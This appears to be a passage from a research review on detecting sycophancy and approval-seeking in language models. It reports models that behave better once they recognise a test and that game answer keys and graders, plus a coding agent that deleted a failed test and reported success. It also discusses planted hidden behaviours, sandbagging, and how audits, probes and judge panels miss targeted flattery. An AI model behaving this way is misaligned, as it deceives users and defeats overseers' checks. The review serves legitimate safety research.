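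A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested how models behave when told they are being evaluated. It gave two models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, then added one sentence to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The odds of cheating fell by a factor of about seven for Fable 5.2 and about 1.2 for Fable 5.1.

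This contrast test varies only the information the model has about being measured. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one rather artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Since publishing, peralice has withdrawn the original title, which called the model paranoid. The difference between the two models is large enough to take seriously, but the experiment needs repeating on more tasks.

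The same post reports that on a wider set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next-best model. While skimming the transcripts that an automated grader had marked as cheating, peralice at first thought the grader was making mistakes, because Fable's explanations sounded honest. But the grader was right. The numbers Fable said it had used were slightly different from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. This bears directly on whether rater-pleasing becomes harder to detect, though it is one reviewer's experience, and peralice did find the problem on a closer look.

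Telling models that someone will check their work has uneven effects. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 leading models on cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions. The strictest listed prohibited behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for published answers toward probing the test's infrastructure, so an auditor who monitored only web searches would have underestimated the problem.

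### Falling scores

Newer models score better on several measures of dishonesty and sycophancy. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports sycophancy scores of 14.5% for GPT-4o and 5.2% for the main GPT-5 model. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

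Some of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 come close to measuring sycophancy. In one, the model gets a direct question about something that doesn't exist, then a question that assumes it exists. A model that denies the thing exists but then answers as if it did is going along with the user against its own knowledge. Opus 4.8 was the most consistent of the Claude models tested. In another test, the model summarized coding work that had partly failed, sometimes after the user had congratulated it. Opus 4.8 left out the important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview.

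The trend is mixed. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.8 when users pressed it to accept a wrong answer to a science problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It complies more often when a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, calls for a false statement that seems fairly harmless.

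A falling score on a flattery benchmark can mean that a model behaves better or that it has learned what developers check, as Cotra argued about deception. Suppose a model flatters in 10% of ordinary conversations. A new version does the same, but recognizes 60% of the benchmark's prompts as tests and never flatters in those. The score falls from 10% to 4%, and users notice no difference. The score would also fall if the new version flattered only the kinds of users the benchmark leaves out.

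Measurements from real use are better because those conversations are not tests. In early measurements on a random sample of ChatGPT's replies, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% lower with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% lower among paying users. Test recognition is unlikely to explain such a large drop, so much of the improvement was probably real. But the replies were scored one conversation at a time, and this method would be most likely to miss subtle or well-aimed flattery.

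Models also still oversell their work in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the nonprofit Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, noted this in its reasoning, and then told the user, with a green check mark, that the tests were converted. The user would have had to read the reasoning or the code to discover the deletion.

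Internal evidence may eventually distinguish between the two readings. While monitoring Opus 4.8's training, Anthropic found cases in which a user objected to a correct claim and the model switched to an answer that agreed with the user. During the switch, an internal feature that Anthropic labels "not legitimate" was active, which suggests that the model's assessment of the claim had not simply changed. If a later model's scores improved and this pattern also became rarer, the improvement would be easier to believe.

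### Flattery that the public noticed

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model flattered all kinds of users, praising their weak ideas and bad decisions. Many of them posted its responses online, so the public soon noticed the problem, which OpenAI's tests had missed.

In its post-mortem, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, for weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This supports a link between rewarding user approval and sycophancy toward real users, although OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The model did not need good theory of mind to flatter users, since praise is likely to please almost anyone.

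The post-mortem also contains weak evidence that the model may have tailored its flattery to individual users. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations with a user made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory gives a model the kind of information about individuals that Williams and colleagues supplied in their notes on simulated patients.

With Llama 4, Meta tailored a model to a known group of raters. Also in April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model's second place on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The model that earned this ranking was an experimental version that Meta had optimized for conversation, and its answers tended to be long, enthusiastic and full of emoji. The version that Meta released came 32nd when the site tested it.

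Meta chose the audience here, so the case is weak evidence about whether a model can identify its raters by itself. It shows how much a model can gain by suiting a particular crowd, at least when the crowd votes quickly on short exchanges. People discovered the difference between the versions because the site published the experimental version's answers and could test the released version alongside it. If a single model had written one way for Arena voters and another for everybody else, there would have been no second version to compare.

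### Softer judgments for distressed users

Researchers reported in 2026 that assistants soften their judgments more when the user seems distressed or lonely. Given the same account of a quarrel with a friend, an assistant might tell a user who sounds calm that they behaved badly, but tell one who mentions having nobody else to talk to that their reaction was understandable. This is among the closest behaviors to targeted approval-seeking that people have observed in released models.

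This softening is also much harder to notice than GPT-4o's flattery, because a softened answer looks like kindness unless someone compares it with the answer a calmer user gets. This gives some support to the claim that better theory of mind makes rater-pleasing harder to detect, although researchers did find the effect once they thought to vary the right trait.

Gentler wording for somebody in distress may be tact, but telling them they were right when they were wrong could hurt them, because a lonely person who believes this may lose the friend as well. The finding also doesn't establish that feedback training is responsible, because a model could have learned the pattern from ordinary text. To show that the ratings are the cause, researchers would need to compare versions of a model saved before and after feedback training, as Huang and Cai did for yielding to pressure.

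Models may also form impressions of users that they don't express. In one transcript from Mythos 5, a writer grew furious about mistakes in a draft and swore at the model. In its visible reasoning, the model called the criticisms legitimate. But descriptions of its activations, generated by an Anthropic tool, repeatedly mentioned an abusive or manipulative user and an assistant that had been giving in to pressure. The tool is unreliable, so one transcript proves little. If the descriptions were accurate, though, the model had formed a judgment of this user that nobody could have learned from its text.

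### Habit or pursuit

All this behavior could come from fixed habits or from flexible pursuit of high scores, and researchers disagree about how much each explains. Anthropic's edits to its training prompts are good evidence for habits, because they made the three showy habits less common while barely reducing grader awareness. The habits therefore seem to depend more on features of the prompt than on any thought about the grader. Many models also don't act as a model seeking approval would. Fable 5.1 still cheated in more than half of its attempts after reading that the test measured its behavior, and four of the models in Kouremetis's study cheated more when warned. GPT-4o's flattery also makes sense as a habit, since a model seeking each user's approval would have noticed that gushing praise irritates some users.

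The evidence that models pursue reward comes from behavior that changes when the expected reward changes. The best evidence is an experiment by Højmark and colleagues in which o3 adopted whichever coding style it had come to believe its grader preferred. The researchers invented the preferences, so o3 could not have chosen the style out of existing habit. In the test where a high score could block deployment, o3's growing attention to the evaluation also depended on the consequences of a high score.

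*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes more explicit cases from Fable 5.2's training. The model knew that a published answer was wrong but suspected that it matched the answer key. It reasoned that an honest answer would score worse, and in some of these cases it deliberately chose the answer it expected to score well. In 2022, Cotra described this conflict between being accurate and matching an evaluator's mistake. N8 Programs doesn't think the model's motives were malicious, but a user who needed the correct answer would still have received the wrong one.

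Fable 5.2 may have learned a newer habit of behaving well whenever a prompt mentions a benchmark. The one sentence that peralice added can't rule this out. A better test would describe the evaluator in words the model is unlikely to have seen in training, or change what the evaluator rewards and see whether the model's behavior follows. Højmark's team ran the second kind of test, so its result is harder to explain as a habit.

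The evidence suggests that both views are partly true of the same models. Habit can explain most of the flattery that people have seen in conversations. Pursuit seems necessary to explain some of what o3 and Fable 5.2 did when software or an answer key was scoring them, and the contrast between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests that pursuit may be becoming more common. So far, the clearest evidence of pursuit comes from coding and from questions with an answer key, where models get a lot of practice at being scored. Either habit or pursuit could explain softer answers to lonely users, and researchers would have to change what the model believes those users reward to find out which.

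## Tests of methods for detecting approval-seeking

Usually only the user reads a chatbot's answer, so flattery that the user doesn't notice will often go undetected.

### What users notice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often leading models side with users and what users think of models that do. It tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on more than 11,000 prompts. On everyday requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions about 48% more often than human advisers did. When the Reddit community had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Some prompts described harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed the act in 47% of the responses that took a clear position.

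The same team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. About two thirds imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read one reply that either took their side or criticized them. The rest discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with either a sycophantic model or one that challenged them.

Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality, and those who received them became more convinced that they were right. In the live chats, this difference was about one point on a seven-point scale. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants described the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as objective at the same rate. Some called the sycophantic model "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view.

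The study is fairly good but indirect evidence that users don't recognize flattery about their own conflicts. Each participant saw only one kind of answer, so nobody could compare the two. Participants also rated objectivity, which is not quite the same as judging whether the model was flattering them. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know that models flatter people. They may know this in general and still miss it in their own conversations.

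Being generally suspicious of AI didn't protect participants from flattery either. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted it less, but the flattery changed their view of the dispute just as much.

The models in these experiments flattered everybody alike, and users already failed to notice, so targeting the flattery can't make them much worse at detecting it. A model also has less to gain from targeting here than in the example of the essay writers, because none of the traits the team measured, including personality and attitudes to AI, significantly changed how much people preferred the sycophantic answers. A model might still exploit differences that the questionnaires didn't cover, but most people seem to like hearing that they were right in a quarrel.

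Few other researchers have asked people what they notice. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that no study in their sample measured how people perceive it. Researchers instead gave the model a description of the user, asked "Are you sure?", planted misleading words or claims about an image, or had another language model judge the answers.

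These methods can misclassify other behavior as sycophancy. A model that drops a correct answer after "Are you sure?" may just be unsure, and one that adapts to a description of the user may be personalizing its answer usefully. Batzner and colleagues recommend calling such results "agreeableness bias" unless researchers have measured human perception. Their criticism also matters for whether better theory of mind makes sycophancy harder to detect, because benchmark scores don't measure whether people are getting worse at noticing it.

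### Why benchmarks miss particular users

Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 requests for feedback on an essay, 20 of them from writers who apologize for their draft. A model that targets these writers as sharply as the one in the earlier worked example would flatter 18 of them but only 2.8% of all the writers, which looks like an excellent score. If the designers didn't think to include apologetic writers, the score would fall to 1% and no breakdown of the results could reveal the problem. This probably helps explain why standard sycophancy benchmarks found nothing wrong with the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues had trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible.

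ELEPHANT, the benchmark that Cheng and colleagues introduced in *Social Sycophancy*, addresses a different gap by covering conversations in which the user states no opinion. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face," the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. An answer can protect the user's face by praising them or avoiding anything that might feel like a correction.

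For example, one user wanted to become more fearless after falling badly on a longboard and nearly being hit by a car. A human adviser replied that fear was a good ally. GPT-4o offered strategies for becoming more fearless, and so accepted an assumption it should have questioned. The table shows how often eight models and human advisers protected face in four ways when answering 3,027 open-ended questions.

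| Behavior | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges or phrases advice indirectly | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests ways to cope but not ways to change the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

GPT-4o labeled the answers, and its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83% of the time. The comparison with people is harder to interpret because strangers giving advice online can be blunt, so some of the models' extra hedging may be ordinary politeness. But the models also accepted dangerous assumptions more often than people did, which is a failure of substance.

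ELEPHANT's averages compare models with people instead of comparing one user with another, so they can reveal blanket approval-seeking that a contrast test would miss but are of little use for detecting targeting. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses a part of ELEPHANT that varies the user. It has 1,000 pairs of posts, and each pair describes the same conflict from opposite sides. If only one person can be right, a model that tells both they were right must be wrong about at least one of them, and the tester doesn't need to know which.

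These pairs can show that a model sides with whoever is asking. To test whether it sides more readily with people who seem lonely, the tester would also have to add signs of loneliness to some of the posts.

The study also compares each model's answers in its chat interface with its answers through the API, which other software uses to access the model. If these differ, a benchmark run through the API will give a wrong estimate of how much flattery people get in the chat interface.

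### Audits of models with planted behaviors

An auditor can follow up on anything odd, which a fixed set of prompts can't do. Researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which they plant a behavior in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game with a model they had trained to exploit errors in reward models and to hide that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim.

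The result is encouraging because exploiting a reward model's errors is a form of approval-seeking. However, four teams are a small sample, and the model exploited reward models' errors rather than a particular person's weaknesses. Auditors did worse in another game that year, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which talking to the models was not enough to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

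People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. They planted each of 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by training some copies on example conversations and others on invented documents that described the behavior. They also trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which made four models per behavior and 56 in total.

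The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each model and set of tools. Three of the planted behaviors resemble approval-seeking.

| Planted behavior | Success with ordinary questioning | Success with the most useful extra tool reported |
|---|---|---|
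| Flatters every user | Reliable | None needed |
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64, using summaries of earlier test conversations |
| Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats others normally | Rare | 15 of 16 on one model and 14 of 16 on another, after making the model write users' messages |

The first and last rows come close to a direct test of whether targeting makes detection harder. Both used the same underlying model, training methods and investigator, and the most important difference was who received the praise. The investigator easily detected the behavior when the model praised everyone, but rarely detected it when the model praised one group until the investigator had a special tool. This is evidence that targeting does make detection harder, although the two behaviors also differed in other ways. The model didn't need theory of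 mind to identify the people it favored, because they said where they worked.

The special tool makes a model continue the conversation from the user's side. When the favoritism model did this, it produced users who said they were from Anthropic. The investigator then described itself as a researcher from different companies and discovered the favoritism.

This may work less well on a model that learned targeting from ordinary feedback. Half of the example conversations used to plant a behavior were meant to demonstrate it or test its limits, so the relevant users were unusually common. If apologetic writers made up 2% of the users in ordinary training, a batch of 100 generated users would include about two, and an investigator would have no particular reason to notice them.

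Training a model not to confess also made audits less successful. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points. The groups also differed in how the researchers had planted the behavior, so training against confession doesn't explain the whole gap.

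These results may understate what a good auditor could do. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger model or an experienced person might think to vary the user's employer without a hint. But narrow training like this can leave obvious traces, which would make the planted behaviors easier to find than habits that developed gradually.

### Reading a model's activations

A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe uses a direction in these numbers that corresponds to some property, such as dishonesty. One way to find the direction is to record the activations for two examples that differ in that property and subtract one list from the other. The probe then multiplies each number in a new answer's activations by the matching number in this difference and adds up the results.

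For example, suppose a dishonest answer has activations (3, 1) and an honest one has (1, 2), though real activations have thousands of numbers. The difference is (2, −1). A new answer with activations (4, 1) scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with (1, 3) scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, so the probe treats the first as more likely to be dishonest.

Researchers often measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe from two versions of a short exchange in which someone asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers yes in one and no in the other. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that Evan Hubinger, MacDiarmid and others had trained to write flawed code whenever a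 trigger appeared in the prompt.

Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own models, whose wrong answers had become more convincing after feedback training. They replaced the simple sum with a small neural network and searched for the best settings, but the probe still did little better than guessing. They concluded that a detector that works on deliberately planted deception may fail on misleading behavior that develops during normal training.

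Wen's result is a good reason to distrust tests on planted behaviors, including AuditBench. A model with a trigger has two distinct ways of behaving, and its activations may differ sharply between them, which would make the planted behavior easier to detect. But the result doesn't show that probes can't find flattery. Wen's models were small and may often have believed their wrong answers, in which case there was no hidden knowledge for a probe to find. A model that praises an essay it has internally judged to be weak would be easier for a probe to detect.

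Other tools turn activations into words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into separate features, which researchers then label with what each seems to represent. These tools can reveal things a model doesn't write, such as Opus 4.8's unstated awareness of graders.

In AuditBench, tools that read a model's internal states helped the investigator find some behaviors, but not targeted praise, which here was favoritism toward Anthropic researchers. One model had a hidden bias against regulating AI. The investigator found it in only 1 of 16 runs with ordinary questioning, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle.

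The choice of prompts may be part of the reason. Sheshadri and colleagues collected the activations for these readouts from 50 general questions about the model. If none of the questions seemed to come from an Anthropic researcher, the model would have been less likely to represent how it treats such people. The bias against regulation did show up on the same questions, so the prompts can't be the whole explanation. Still, a tool that reads activations, like a benchmark, can miss targeting if nobody runs it on conversations where the targeting would occur.

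Internal tools can also raise false alarms. The researchers added a direction associated with honesty to the models' activations, hoping to make the models reveal what they were hiding. The models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads, so its success rate across all models fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

### Training a model to report on itself

A simpler approach is to ask the model whether it was flattering the user. Its answer is unreliable because training usually rewards models for being accurate about the world but seldom for being accurate about their own behavior. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tries to fix this by rewarding accurate self-reports.

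The researchers added a role called the observer to the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same network as the assistant but only answers questions about what the assistant did or will do. In one training exercise, the observer reads a prompt and predicts some feature of the assistant's reply. In another, it sees how often the assistant behaves a certain way and predicts how often the assistant would do so if the prompt were different. The researchers then run the assistant and reward the observer for correct predictions.

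The tests used tasks outside the observer's training data, including one on sycophancy. In that test, the assistant had judged who was at fault in a dispute after the user gave an opinion, and the observer had to say whether the assistant would have reached a different conclusion if the user had given none. The other tests covered lies, cheating on code and similar problems. The table shows each method's average AUROC over five groups of tests.

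| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be more honest in general | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model that reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |

On sycophancy alone, the observer scored 0.863. The honesty-trained assistant scored about the same, 0.868, when the researchers also prompted it to be candid. Two larger models trained on the same data as the observer scored only about 0.6, so the observer's score seems to depend on sharing the assistant's network as well as on the training data.

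The observer could help detect targeting because a reviewer can ask it about any trait. For any real conversation, the reviewer could ask whether the feedback would have been harsher if the writer hadn't apologized, then ask similar questions about the writer's age, mood and job. The reviewer wouldn't have to invent test users or recognize flattery by reading the answer. But the sycophancy test covered only the effect of a stated opinion, and influences the user never states may be harder for the observer to judge.

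A flag from a detector of this quality is less likely to be correct when the behavior is rare. A detector with an AUROC of 0.863 might catch 78% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flag 22% of honest ones. If half of all answers are sycophantic, as in the test, 78% of its flags are correct. If a targeting model flatters in only 2.8% of conversations, the detector correctly flags 0.028 × 0.78 = 2.2% of all conversations and wrongly flags 0.972 × 0.22 = 21.4%, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. A stricter threshold would raise that share but miss more of the flattery.

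The researchers tested only one model, with reasoning turned off, and didn't test models with hidden objectives. Training a model against any monitor can teach it to conceal a behavior instead of giving it up, so they recommend against using the observer's reports to train the assistant.

### Contrast tests

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses a contrast test to identify which answers the user's opinion changed. In one case, someone asks whether it was wrong not to tip when picking up food. Qwen said no in 14 of 15 attempts when the user gave no opinion, but yes in 4 of 5 when the user added that the person was in the wrong.

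Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers asked each neutral question five times in each of three wordings. They kept a question only if at least four of the five answers agreed for every wording and all three wordings gave the same result. They then added a user opinion that opposed the model's answer and asked five more times. They counted the case as sycophantic if at least four answers followed the user, and as not sycophantic if at least four kept to the original view. They discarded the rest, so the observer saw only clear cases.

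Models can also change their answers for reasons unrelated to pleasing anyone. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University cites research in which changing the pronouns or tone of a Reddit dilemma could reverse a model's advice. A tester who adds an apology to an essay and gets warmer feedback therefore needs a comparison, such as the same essay with a sentence of similar length about the weather. Huang and Cai used a neutral remark for the same purpose.

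A contrast test detects targeting only if the tester varies the right trait. Better theory of mind could make targeting harder to detect, because a model that reads people well might respond to a combination of traits. Suppose a model flatters only writers who are apologetic, young and isolated. The tester can detect this without trying every combination, by adding an apology to one essay in each pair and flipping a coin for each of the other two traits to decide whether both essays show it. The feedback will then change in about a quarter of the pairs.

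That would be obvious after 100 pairs. But if only one test writer in ten is young and, independently, one in ten is isolated, the feedback will change in only 1% of pairs, and a run of 100 pairs will have a 37% chance of showing no change. Testers should therefore make unusual traits common in the test. They can look for candidate traits in real conversations or in conversations where a model writes the user's side.

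### Does detection get harder as models improve?

Researchers could test directly whether approval-seeking is harder to detect in more capable models. They would plant one behavior, such as praising insecure writers, in a series of increasingly capable models and give all the models to the same auditors. The audits in AuditBench and the experiments on introspective oversight each used a single main model, so they can't show a trend across capability levels.

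AuditBench could support a small first attempt, because Sheshadri and colleagues also planted all 14 behaviors in Qwen 3 14B and released both sets of models. But the comparison would be weak, because the two models come from different companies and one might be easier to audit for reasons unrelated to capability.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* cites 2026 work by OpenAI suggesting that written reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring models as they become more capable. That work concerns misbehavior in general, and any decline could have many causes besides theory of mind.

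To separate those causes, researchers would need models that differ mainly in how well they predict evaluators. They could start with two identical copies of a model, train one to predict raters' judgments, plant the same rule in both for which users to praise, and check that both praise those users equally often. If auditors caught the better predictor less often, the difference would probably come from how it flattered people, for example by choosing praise that sounded more justified. To test whether users can detect the flattery, the researchers could show people two answers from the same copy, one flattering and one honest, and ask which was flattering.

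## Tests of rater rotation and of hiding the rater from the model

A model learns a rater's weaknesses from that rater's scores. An obvious remedy is rater rotation, or changing who scores the answers, so that a trick that pleases one rater doesn't always get a high score.

Suppose four raters take turns in random order, and each has a different quirk, such as a liking for bullet points or for compliments. Catering to one rater's quirk gains 0.3 points with that rater and loses 0.1 with each of the others. A model that can't tell the raters apart gains 0.25 × 0.3 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0 on average, so training doesn't favor catering to the quirk. A model that recognizes the raters can cater to a quirk only when the rater who has it comes up, and gains 0.3 each time. If it learns all four quirks, it gains 0.3 on every answer.

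| Habit | Average gain if the model can't tell raters apart | Average gain if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Plays to one rater's quirk | 0 | +0.075 |
| Plays to a different quirk for each rater | 0 | +0.3 |
| Does something every rater overrates by 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The habit in the last row exploits a bias that all four raters share, such as trusting confident answers, and rotation doesn't affect it.

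Rotation therefore depends on blinding, or hiding from the model who will score it, and the blinding has to be very good. If the model guesses the rater correctly with probability p and plays to the guessed rater's quirk, its average gain is 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4p − 0.1. This is positive when p is above 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, so any real clue to the rater's identity lets the model raise its average score by tailoring. Tailoring is easier to prevent when the quirk annoys the other raters more. If each of them took off 0.2 points instead of 0.1, the model would have to guess right more than 40% of the time to gain from it.

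Williams and colleagues' experiment used a varied pool of simulated therapy patients as raters but did not hide them from the model. Notes revealed which users were susceptible, and the model learned to target them. No published experiment seems to have trained a model twice on a rotating set of human raters, once with their identities visible and once with them hidden. The closest tests combine or vary automated graders and mostly concern the reward link of the chain.

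### Averaging several reward models

All four raters could score every answer instead of taking turns, and the developer could use the average score. The model would then gain nothing by catering to one rater's quirk, even if it knew who the raters were, because the other three would give the answer lower scores. This takes four times as many ratings, which is affordable with reward models but expensive with people.

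Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried this with groups of reward models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two cautious ways they combined the scores. One used only the lowest score, and the other subtracted a penalty when the reward models disagreed. In the example, an answer that plays to one quirk changes the four scores by +0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. The lowest change is −0.1, so playing to the quirk now lowers the model's score. But an answer that exploits the shared bias raises all four scores by 0.2, so the lowest change is still +0.2 and there is no disagreement to penalize.

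Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models did better than single models but did not eliminate reward gaming, because all the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

The mathematics shows why adding members can't solve this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u that is the judge's own. If the judges' own errors are independent and equally large, then for J judges:

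variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Suppose the error that all judges share, c, has a variance of 1, and each judge's independent error, u, has a variance of 4. The error variance is 5 for one judge, 2 for the average of four judges, and 1.04 for the average of a hundred. Adding more judges cannot reduce it below 1. Disagreement between judges depends only on u, so they can agree closely even when they are all wrong.

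Developers can't detect the shared error from the judges' scores either. If flattering answers were 0.2 points worse than the developer thinks, and every judge overrated them by 0.2 points more, every score would stay the same. Developers need outside evidence about quality to tell the two situations apart. A single stronger judge isn't quite enough, because random errors in its scores look exactly like an error that all the other judges share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two checks that work differently, such as an exact test of correctness and a judge from outside the ensemble.

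### How many opinions a panel really contains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of nine models from seven developers overlap when the models act as judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel contains as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The models answered three sets of 1,000 reasoning questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

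On the first set, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On the other two sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

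Other panels show a similar loss. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels on product data, 21 judging set-ups were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt for a family already on the panel. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even when it contains few independent opinions.

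Rotation may work better with human raters. Kohli made the same calculation for human annotators and found that they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the questions. But none of these three studies trained a model on the panel's verdicts. Training would make shared errors matter more, because a model gains most from errors that every judge makes.

Yue and Vance also trained models on the majority vote of a panel of five judges. The panel replaced a single judge that was equally strict overall, and training on that judge's verdicts had led their models to stop naming capitals of former states. The panel still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about these capitals, and the two main models then refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they could name before training.

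Removing the judge worked better. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 of the model's answers to each training question. If at least 20 answers agreed, the researchers rewarded the model for giving that answer, and otherwise they rewarded it for saying "I don't know." The trained models scored within 0.2 points, on a 100-point scale, of models trained with the answer key, and they refused to answer for only 9–11% of the capitals they had known.

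Training a model on its own most common answers leaves no evaluator for it to flatter, but it would still reinforce flattery if that were the model's usual response to a nervous writer. The method also did worse where a model was overconfident. On one set of questions, Qwen often gave the same wrong answer in most of its samples, and it scored 3.4 points lower after training on its own answers than after training on the answer key.

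### Changing the criteria at every step

The closest experiment to blind rotation varied what a judge scored instead of who did the scoring. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it was well organized or mentioned a particular risk. At each training step, the researchers ignored a random selection of the criteria. They used the same remaining criteria for every answer to a given prompt so that the scores were comparable, but the model couldn't predict which criteria would count.

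A stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models on separate benchmarks using the full lists. The table shows the models' average scores late in training, in percent.

| Model size and subject | All criteria | About 30% ignored | About 50% ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
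| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Rotation helped in nearly every comparison, but it only slowed the gaming of the criteria. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak when all the criteria counted, and 16.4 points when only half counted. For the largest model on medical questions, ignoring 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than ignoring none, perhaps because too few were left to cover what makes an answer good.

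Near-duplicate criteria weakened the effect. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, a tidy layout still earns something 87.5% of the time. When Yang's team grouped similar criteria and dropped each group together, the stronger judge's scores rose further in both subjects and at every model size. Rater rotation probably has the same weakness, because replacing one annotator with a colleague who had the same training and instructions may change very little.

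### Scoring answers again with judges kept out of training

A second rater can also help detect tailoring. In the example of four raters, an answer tailored to one rater's quirk gains 0.3 with that rater and loses 0.1 with any other. If a developer sends the finished answer to a different rater, the 0.4-point gap can reveal the tailoring, however well the model predicted the original rater's preferences. A rater who was never part of training is best, because the model has had no chance to learn what they like.

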